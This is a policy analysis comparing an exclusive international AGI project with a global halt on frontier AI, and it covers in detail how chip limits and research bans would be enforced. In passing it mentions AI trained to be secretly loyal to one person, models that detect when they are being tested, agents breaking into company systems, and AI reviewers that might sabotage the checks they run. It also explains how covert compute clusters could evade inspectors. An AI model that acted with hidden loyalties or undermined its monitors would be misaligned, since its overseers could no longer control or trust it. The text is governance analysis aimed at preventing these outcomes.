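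At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of a country. They might train the project's AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. Outside experts could discover this, but a merger would leave fewer of them with the necessary skills.

Better rules could reduce the danger. Several companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But competing companies must please customers to survive, whereas a monopoly would please them only because of a policy that its leaders could later abandon. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan for a single project that came close to solving this problem.

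They suggest two ways to limit the concentration of power. A single project could do only pre-training and safety tests, and give private companies models nearly as good as its best. Alternatively, several developers could keep building models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one.

Whether the danger of dictatorship outweighs the benefits of pooling depends on how likely misalignment is. Suppose a single project that avoids a misalignment catastrophe has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship, which would be just as bad, and that separate developers would never lead to a dictatorship. If each project has a 1% chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe, the total risk of catastrophe or dictatorship is 11% with one project and 5% with five, so pooling is worse. If each has a 10% chance, the totals are 19% and 41%, so pooling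 is better.

With these invented numbers, pooling becomes safer once the misalignment risk from all five attempts together reaches about 12%. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain why they lean against a merger. They acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is so likely that one project is hardly better than five. The case for pooling is strongest for people whose estimates lie in between.

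### A project that includes China

Davidson and Hadshar analysed a Western project, by which they mostly mean an American one. If China joined, some of the effects they describe would strengthen and others would weaken or disappear.

| Effect | Western project | Project that includes China |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | China might speed up in response | The main race would end, unless a member kept a covert project |
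| Pooled computing | Faster progress and perhaps a larger lead | Even more computing, but less reason to hurry |
| Theft of weights | China would have a stronger motive | China would have less need to steal, though members' staff could leak secrets |
| Concentrated power | One project, close to the US government | No competing project anywhere, but more than one powerful government involved |
| Research approaches | Fewer in the West | Fewer in the world |

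Davidson and Hadshar's verdict therefore does not apply directly to a joint project with China. They doubt that a Western merger would do much to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, partly because they expect China to speed up in response. A joint project would remove that objection. However, their warnings about monopoly would apply more strongly, because no independent developer would remain in either country to expose wrongdoing in the other.

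For now, a Western project looks much more likely. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (VOA uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general.) The partners include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia, four of the countries that Forethought wants as founders of Intelsat for AGI. Asked about the agreement, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

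Cooperation between Washington and Beijing has not gone far. In September, officials discussed an emergency system for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but it was still not working two months later. President Trump and President Xi later agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement from the meeting mentioned the agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out a treaty banning frontier training outside one project.

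Forethought's draft treaty would give China little reason to join. Even if China bought the entire 23% of shares available to later members, the nine founders would still have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds and enough to pass every major decision without China's support. China would have to stop its own frontier developers or seek the project's approval for their largest training runs. In return, it would get a share of the profits but almost no power to block decisions.

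### Whether members would check one another

Forethought answers the worry about concentrated power by arguing that governments in a coalition would restrain one another, because each would fear domination by the others and demand checks and balances before joining. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. The median leader of a democratic coalition is therefore much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. For instance, if each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting unchecked power, the chance that five or more did would be only about 0.1%.

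This works if every leader has an equal vote. Under Intelsat for AGI, the American president would settle ordinary questions alone, so the chance would return to 10%. Other members would have more influence over major decisions, including limits on the goals the project gives its AI. Forethought suggests, for example, a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. But this protection depends on the six-founder condition, which the draft treaty omits.

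Votes would not restrain a project that became powerful enough to ignore them, which is Davidson and Hadshar's main worry. Forethought's split weights and kill switches would be stronger protection, but members would need both in place before the project built anything that could get around them.

These checks would protect members more than outsiders. Nine governments could agree to dominate the countries outside their coalition, despite the treaty's promise to respect their sovereignty. If China joined with real voting power, it and the United States would each have strong reason to resist control by the other. But Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, which it expects to be more open to moral reflection and compromise than authoritarian governments, so the members best placed to end the race are not the ones it would trust most with superintelligence.

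Mutual suspicion is also poor protection against misalignment. Japanese officials might quickly notice an American attempt to seize the project, because they would be looking for one. But if American and Japanese experts relied on the same safety tests, and those tests missed the problem as Anthropic's audits did, neither government would see a reason to object.

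## The case for halting development directly

Supporters of a direct halt would leave the joint project out and seek only the ban that it would need anyway. Step by step, they argue that:

1. Developers are not on course to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.
2. An exclusive project works only if governments ban comparable development everywhere else.
3. Enforcing that ban takes the same inspectors, chip controls and penalties whether or not one laboratory is exempt.
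4. The exempt laboratory adds a risk of its own.
5. Therefore a ban without the project is safer than a ban with it, and governments should seek the ban alone.

Scher and colleagues support the first premise with expert opinion as well as the failures of present models. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The survey measures opinion rather than risk, and most respondents gave a figure below 10%. But the premise requires only that nobody can show alignment will succeed in time, which is true so far.

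The third premise is the most doubtful, because exempting one laboratory could change how well the ban holds. Countries that received a share of the project's profits would have less reason to break the rules, and researchers who might otherwise join a covert project would have legal jobs. But the project would also create new models worth stealing and train people in the techniques the ban is meant to suppress. Scher and colleagues would instead attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

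A short formula shows what this trade-off is worth. Let *q* be the chance that the ban fails, *c* the chance of catastrophe if it does, and *p* the risk from the exempt project while the ban holds. The overall risk is

*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

With no exempt project, *p* is zero. If the ban has a 30% chance of failing and *c* is 50%, the risk is 15%. If the promise of shared profits cuts the chance of failure to 20%, the first term falls to 10%, and including the project reduces the overall risk as long as *p* is below about 6%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out any risk that returns when a halt ends. But someone who puts the project's own risk at 95% should reject the exemption no matter how much it helps enforcement, while someone who puts it at 1% might well accept it.

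### Red lines before laboratories

Some advocates of a halt are campaigning instead for a "CERN for AI", since an invitation to build something together is more attractive than a demand for a ban. A critic argued in 2026 that this strategy is a distraction. If catastrophe could be only a few years away, and the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research, then a new laboratory two or three model generations behind the leaders will do little for safety. The critic argued that governments should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to check that developers respect them.

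The same critic would back a single project if it came with a pause and merged the leading laboratories, but expects the heads of the companies to refuse. The critic is therefore arguing against the plans that governments are most likely to fund, such as the European ones, and not against exclusive projects like MAGIC.

The precedents for this order are weaker than the critic suggests. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the ozone agreements began with a commitment to research. The European Union's AI Act fits better, because legislators passed it before experts had settled all its thresholds.

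A better reason to start with the ban is that it would be useful even if the later steps never happened. If governments instead founded a laboratory first and then failed to agree on a limit, they would have added a developer to the race. Even MAGIC's sponsors planned to begin with national bans. One of them, Miotti, wrote in September 2026 that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Scher and colleagues would work up to a full halt in stages, starting with transparency and other measures that build confidence between governments.

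### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

An opponent of a pause argued in 2023 that it would cripple the research it was meant to help. Researchers find faults by testing models, correcting them and testing again. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the opponent considered fairly well aligned already. The opponent argued that this would bring back the conditions before 2020, when researchers had no capable general-purpose models to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading.

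Events since then support only half of this argument. Researchers have learned things from stronger models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, including that a model may detect when it is being tested and that a large group of agents may break into another company's systems. But these discoveries count against the optimism of 2023, because failures became more serious as models became more capable. A pause in 2023 would have prevented these dangers, although researchers would have known less about them.

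A halt today would leave researchers with much better material than the small models that the automated experiments of 2026 mostly used. MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying existing frontier models and would allow some larger training runs for safety evaluations. But they could not easily check whether a fix still works in the next, more capable model. An exclusive project could run that test, which is the best reason to exempt one from the halt. The strength of that reason depends on whether the next model could itself be too dangerous to build.

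Some people would accept a short pause in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AGIs might be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more likely to help but also more dangerous if misaligned. Researchers would have to be confident either that the systems shared their aims or that systems with different aims could still be made to do useful work. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Even under a halt on new models, researchers could still automate whatever alignment research the existing ones can do.

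### What piles up during a halt

Opponents also expect AI to improve abruptly when a halt ends, because chips would keep improving during it. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, developers could afford training runs 16 times larger after ten years and 256 times larger after twenty. They might then skip the intermediate models that researchers could have learned from.

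MIRI's limits on chip research would slow this, but factories could still make existing designs, so the stock of chips would grow. Sanders, the US senator behind the main bill to ban superintelligence, has also proposed limiting the stock itself. His draft Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres in the US, but not abroad, until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

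How a halt ends matters more than the size of the chip stockpile. If governments raised the limit tenfold each year, going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take three years, however many chips were idle. The danger is a sudden collapse, in which a major power leaves and everyone starts training at once. An exclusive project would have one advantage here, because its staff would already have studied models above the limit. But if the project broke up, its staff might take that knowledge home to rival national programmes.

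### If only the cautious stop

If a halt bound only careful developers, less careful ones would take the lead in AI. An opponent of a pause argued in 2023 that campaigners imagine every capable country taking part, but that they would probably get a pause without some of those countries. The researchers least concerned about safety would then move abroad or rent computing power there, and governments outside the agreement would invest more in AI to get ahead.

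The main American proposal to halt development directly is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced on 23 September 2026. According to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for it. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input.

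The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but the US would begin its pause without waiting for China. Chinese models trail American ones by seven or eight months, and setting up a cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take longer than that. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* also raises the worry that companies abroad might keep building what American law prohibits.

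The scope of the permanent ban is also unclear. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". In the press release, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. The first definition would ban AGI and perhaps some current models, while the second would ban only more capable systems. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, but inspectors could not safely test for that capability, which is also a problem with MIRI's similar definition. The bill's temporary pause would probably do more than its permanent ban, since officials can more easily tell whether a company is training a large model than whether the model surpasses people.

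None of this is an argument against a global halt, and Scher and colleagues agree that a halt has to cover every country. An exclusive project has the same problem, because a ban that exempts one American laboratory wouldn't bind China either. The difficulty is getting from a national halt to an international one. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models at once and the government to negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. The talks would then have to finish before the United States lost its lead, which would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections.

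Some company heads say they would pause or slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such statements are easy to make while nobody expects others to stop. But if they are sincere, the race is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and a verified halt could be stable.

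### The price of waiting

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI abilities, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information, governments might abuse some of their new powers, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

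Supporters of AI argue that superintelligence could cure diseases, address climate change and eliminate scarcity. A halt would not postpone all of these benefits, because people could keep using today's models and researchers could build specialised systems for medicine and science. But if the largest benefits would come from general-purpose AI, people would go without them for as long as the halt lasted.

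How long a halt is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of just over 8 billion. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. To save as many people who are alive now, that delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. By that measure, eliminating a 10% risk entirely would justify a halt of just under 14 years, but not one of several decades.

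How long a halt is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, eliminating the same 10% risk would justify a halt of nearly 140 years. Counting future generations, who would never live if humanity died out, also strengthens the case for waiting. A 10% risk therefore justifies some halt on almost any view, but whether it justifies decades is more open than Scher and colleagues' argument suggests. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because governments would also need years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

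Others hope to keep the benefits of AI by building better defences against its misuse. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders have the advantage in the long run, attackers may move first. For example, AI systems might become able to hack essential software before programmers have secured all of it.

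Waiting to see whether AI becomes dangerous before halting development would avoid these drawbacks for now. But if the halt came too late, governments would have to control the use of dangerous models as well as their training. During the wait, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might begin to build secret facilities.

### A halt that never ends

Opponents also fear that a global authority strong enough to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers, but think the present course is much more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They propose limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control between countries and making their use transparent.

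Enforcing MAGIC's ban would require much the same monitoring of everyone else as a moratorium would, and the people who ran MAGIC would also control the most capable AI in the world. Anyone who rejects a moratorium because of the surveillance it needs should therefore reject MAGIC too.

Monitoring would have to become more intrusive if algorithms kept improving. If the computing needed kept falling threefold each year, then in about two and a half years a single chip could do what takes 16 today. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for proposing to ban some research, though they admit such bans are normally a bad idea. They also worry that a method other than deep learning, the approach behind current models, might need far less computing.

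Whether a halt would last too long or not long enough therefore depends heavily on the ban on research. If the ban worked, governments could maintain the halt for decades by monitoring large data centres, but if it failed, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or give up. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to compare the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence with the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

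Recent proposals differ on whether the ban should ever end. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once its conditions were met, whereas Sanders and Casar would make theirs permanent. A later Congress could repeal their ban, but it would have no agreed test for when to do so.

### Is a halt harder to get than an exclusive project?

Many people assume that a joint project is more realistic than a halt because it offers governments something in return for their restraint. Its founders could promise cures, profits and a share of control, while a halt mainly offers safety from a danger that many leaders doubt.

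But founding an exclusive project also takes more agreement. Under either plan, the United States and China would have to stop their companies from training above some limit and let foreigners check compliance. A project would also require them to merge companies that compete fiercely and to settle who votes, where the data centres go, who owns the results and what goals to give the AI. In late November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI believes in "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies that hold this view might accept a common limit more readily than a merger.

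OpenAI has already proposed limits on superintelligence. In the same post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the company has not settled how anyone would enforce the limits, so the proposal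 is far from a moratorium, though much closer to one than to a merger.

Public support also seems stronger for slowing down than for pooling. The October 2025 statement attracted many signatures, and in a September 2026 poll 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Irreplaceable, a new group, has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Exclusive projects have mostly attracted designs from think tanks. However, people who think AI is moving too fast may not support a halt lasting decades, and the poll did not measure how they would feel about its drawbacks.

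A halt is probably easier to define and campaign for than an international project, but a project more easily wins the support of a government that already wants superintelligence, as the US government does at the end of 2026.

### The political position in December 2026

President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He seemed unaware that the word has a technical meaning, since in the same speech he told officials to call all AI "super intelligence". He sounded slightly more cautious at a summit in China in November, where he described the technology as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, according to VOA. His opposition to international regulation is still an obstacle to a treaty for either plan.

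Congress is changing more quickly. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

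These majorities are too small to pass a halt over the president's objection. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An exclusive project founded by treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve the treaty.

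Democrats do not agree on a halt either. According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals in Congress include federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory reporting of incidents. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. These measures would not halt development, but they would give officials some of the information needed to enforce a limit later.

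Other governments have made stronger statements. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls but demanded binding measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

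China's government also says that AI must remain under human control, and it agreed in September to a dialogue with the United States. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the dialogue and the planned channel for reporting incidents to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such measures can prevent misunderstandings between rivals, and the hotline led to further agreements in the 1980s. But these measures are voluntary and easy to abandon. The dialogue does not restrain either country's AI development and includes no means of verification or enforcement.

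## What each plan assumes about enforcement

A government that halts its own companies will want evidence that its rivals have halted theirs. Under either plan, inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what people use them for. They would also have to stop forbidden research and look for covert projects, meaning development hidden from an agreement's parties or inspectors. Governments would then need a way to respond to anyone caught breaking the rules.

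Supporters of a direct halt assume that enforcement takes the same effort whether or not one laboratory is exempt. This is roughly true for chips, as long as both plans set the same limit. The assumption is weaker for research, because an exempt laboratory would keep making the kind of discovery that inspectors were trying to prevent elsewhere.

### How small a hidden cluster can break the rules

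The compute threshold determines the smallest group of chips that inspectors have to worry about. The table again assumes H100 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
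| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

MIRI's moratorium and MAGIC both set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed that in 12 days, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. MIRI's draft covers any cluster of more than 16 chips (two servers' worth). Intelsat for AGI sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP. Exceeding that in two years would take about 16,000 chips, enough to fill a large data centre.

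MAGIC would therefore need about as thorough a search as MIRI's moratorium. Intelsat for AGI is also an exclusive project, but it would need a much easier search. However, its rule would prevent much less, because members could train far larger models without approval.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips, traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house about 15%. That leaves up to 4.5 million chips with no traced owner. Epoch AI uses public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so intelligence agencies probably know more.

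Large sites are easy to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the transmission lines that supply that much power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a few electric ovens, and could sit in an ordinary office. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because small sites look like other buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

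Governments have other ways to find small clusters at home. They can require owners to report them, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and offer to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues expect such methods to bring every cluster above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years, in which time an undeclared cluster of 99 chips could finish six forbidden training runs. Yet the researchers' draft gives members only 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, so members would probably miss the deadline.

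A government would also have to convince its rivals that it had searched honestly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared satellite images, records from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also check the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at reactors. Smuggling makes the supplier records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by 2025. Even the lower figure is enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each.

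*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* makes enforcement sound easier than this. It proposes that cloud-computing companies block large training runs, and says this would need no new monitoring within each country because these companies already track the size of their customers' runs. It also cites a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. But cloud companies cannot block someone who owns the chips, and breaking MAGIC's limit takes far fewer chips than training a leading model. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

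Intelsat for AGI would have less trouble with small clusters, but that advantage depends on hidden chips having to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training methods will let many data centres train a model together. A cheat could then spread 16,000 chips over 16 sites, each hard to find. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than looking for buildings.

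### Tracking new chips

If every new chip were monitored from production, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Monitoring new chips is probably the most practical part of enforcement, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies make most of the specialized memory these chips use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

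Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, do a count there and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Taiwan might not be able to sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without signing, as it does at its nuclear facilities.

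Future chips might report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits. A chip would answer messages from several servers in known places, and the delay in each answer would show the chip's maximum distance from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so engineers first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two.

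Both plans need this tracking. MAGIC would have members keep a directory of chips, and MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. The plans differ in the chips that factories would keep making. MIRI's draft would stop research on more efficient designs and let the Executive Council cap yearly production. Intelsat for AGI would fund ever larger training runs and let its members buy the best chips available, giving manufacturers a strong incentive to improve them. With each new generation of chips, a forbidden run would need fewer chips and less electricity, which would make hidden data centres harder to spot.

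### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden training, because both plans let people keep using existing models and most chips would therefore stay on. MIRI's draft would require switching chips off wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance any other way.

One approach resembles an audit. The owner of a data centre logs every job, and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden run. How much they need to verify depends heavily on the threshold. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so to rule one out, the owner would have to account for more than 96% of the time. A run spread over a year would take up only 0.3% of the chips' time. At 10^27 FLOP, auditing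 this data centre would be easy, because the run would occupy every chip for more than three years.

To verify the log, inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Inferring a chip's work from its power consumption is less intrusive, but a government could probably disguise the work.

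Inspectors could use a cruder method that may be more reliable, which is to connect small groups of chips to one another only by slow cables. This would hinder training, during which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but not the answering of questions, during which a model sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips and think that minor changes to existing technology would be enough. This would work well under Intelsat for AGI, since 128 chips would need almost 250 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But they would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, so MIRI's moratorium and MAGIC would need either an additional check or much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest current models.

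Engineers might eventually attach a secure processor to each chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connected to, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the device. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take less than two years to design and test. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips. Until such devices exist, inspectors would have to be on site, including in military data centres, where governments would resist them most.

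### Why chip limits lead to research limits

If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years will be able to do what takes 27 times as much computing today (3^3). If the yearly cut is sixfold, the factor is 216 (6^3).

Governments could lower the limit to keep the same abilities out of reach, but within three years it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP with threefold progress a year, or 5 × 10^21 with sixfold. Sixteen chips would reach the first limit in about four weeks and the second in three days. A single chip would need only 14 months for the first or eight weeks for the second. Starting with a higher limit only delays the problem. Intelsat for AGI's limit is 1,000 times MAGIC's, but threefold progress would cancel out that difference in a little over six years, and sixfold progress in under four.

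MAGIC relies mainly on lowering its compute limit, so it would soon have to monitor individual chips. MIRI's draft bans some research to keep such monitoring from becoming necessary.

A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up to MIRI's draft, cites Peter Barnett's study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. Under the draft, a laboratory could legally own 16 of these chips without any monitoring.

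But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers who wanted to be sure of an idea would therefore need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. The number of researchers who matter to frontier AI is also small, in the thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate.

Most people would probably stop if the research became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement in algorithms would take a decade instead of a year. Over a 20-year halt, algorithms would improve ninefold, compared with about 3.5 billion times at the current rate. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers could try the most promising ideas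 first. But even a ban that some researchers evade could allow a halt to last when it would otherwise fail within a few years.

### How inspectors would check a ban on research

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or prevent violations. Some are for organisations that inspectors already know about, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which could keep running their existing models. Auditors could work in their offices full time, as nuclear inspectors do at American power stations. Researchers could register their plans before starting and submit results before publishing. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Governments could introduce such statements almost at once, but these would do little against a competent organisation determined to cheat.

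AI systems might do much of the checking. They could read all of a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, so that human inspectors never saw the company's secrets. Scher rates this among the best methods for known organisations, but it isn't ready. Inspectors would need proof that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing system, and that the system would not sabotage the checks itself. The last condition is awkward because the agreement's members would be relying on AI after stopping its development out of distrust.

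Inspectors could also review the methods that people use on monitored chips. Suppose a covert team discovers a better algorithm on eight hidden chips. To build a powerful model with it, the team would probably need a large data centre, and inspectors will know about most of those. If inspectors allow only methods that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, the team cannot use its discovery in the centres they monitor. MIRI's list of approved methods is a version of this check. It lets the chip limits and the research ban support each other, but it fails if the team has a large data centre of its own.

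The spread of AI systems that can do AI research would weaken most of these checks. Such systems are easy to copy, and they don't have colleagues who might report them. Scher points out that a covert project currently needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once models could do the research. Inspectors could watch what models do on monitored chips, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all chips. This is a strong reason to reach an agreement early. Scher is unsure how easily governments could verify a ban on research.

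### Covert projects

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they would escape every check on declared chips. Finding them would fall mainly to intelligence agencies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies look for front companies, factories that could become data centres, and sudden changes in AI researchers' behaviour. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one.

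Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant about the rewards, which governments might see as bribes to betray one's country.

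Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each member of staff had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance of exposure within a year would be 87% for a project with 200 people and about 10% for one with ten. A government would choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be lower. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* notes that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret for four years, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The paper offers this as evidence that MAGIC could protect its secrets, but the example is also evidence that a government could hide a rival to MAGIC.

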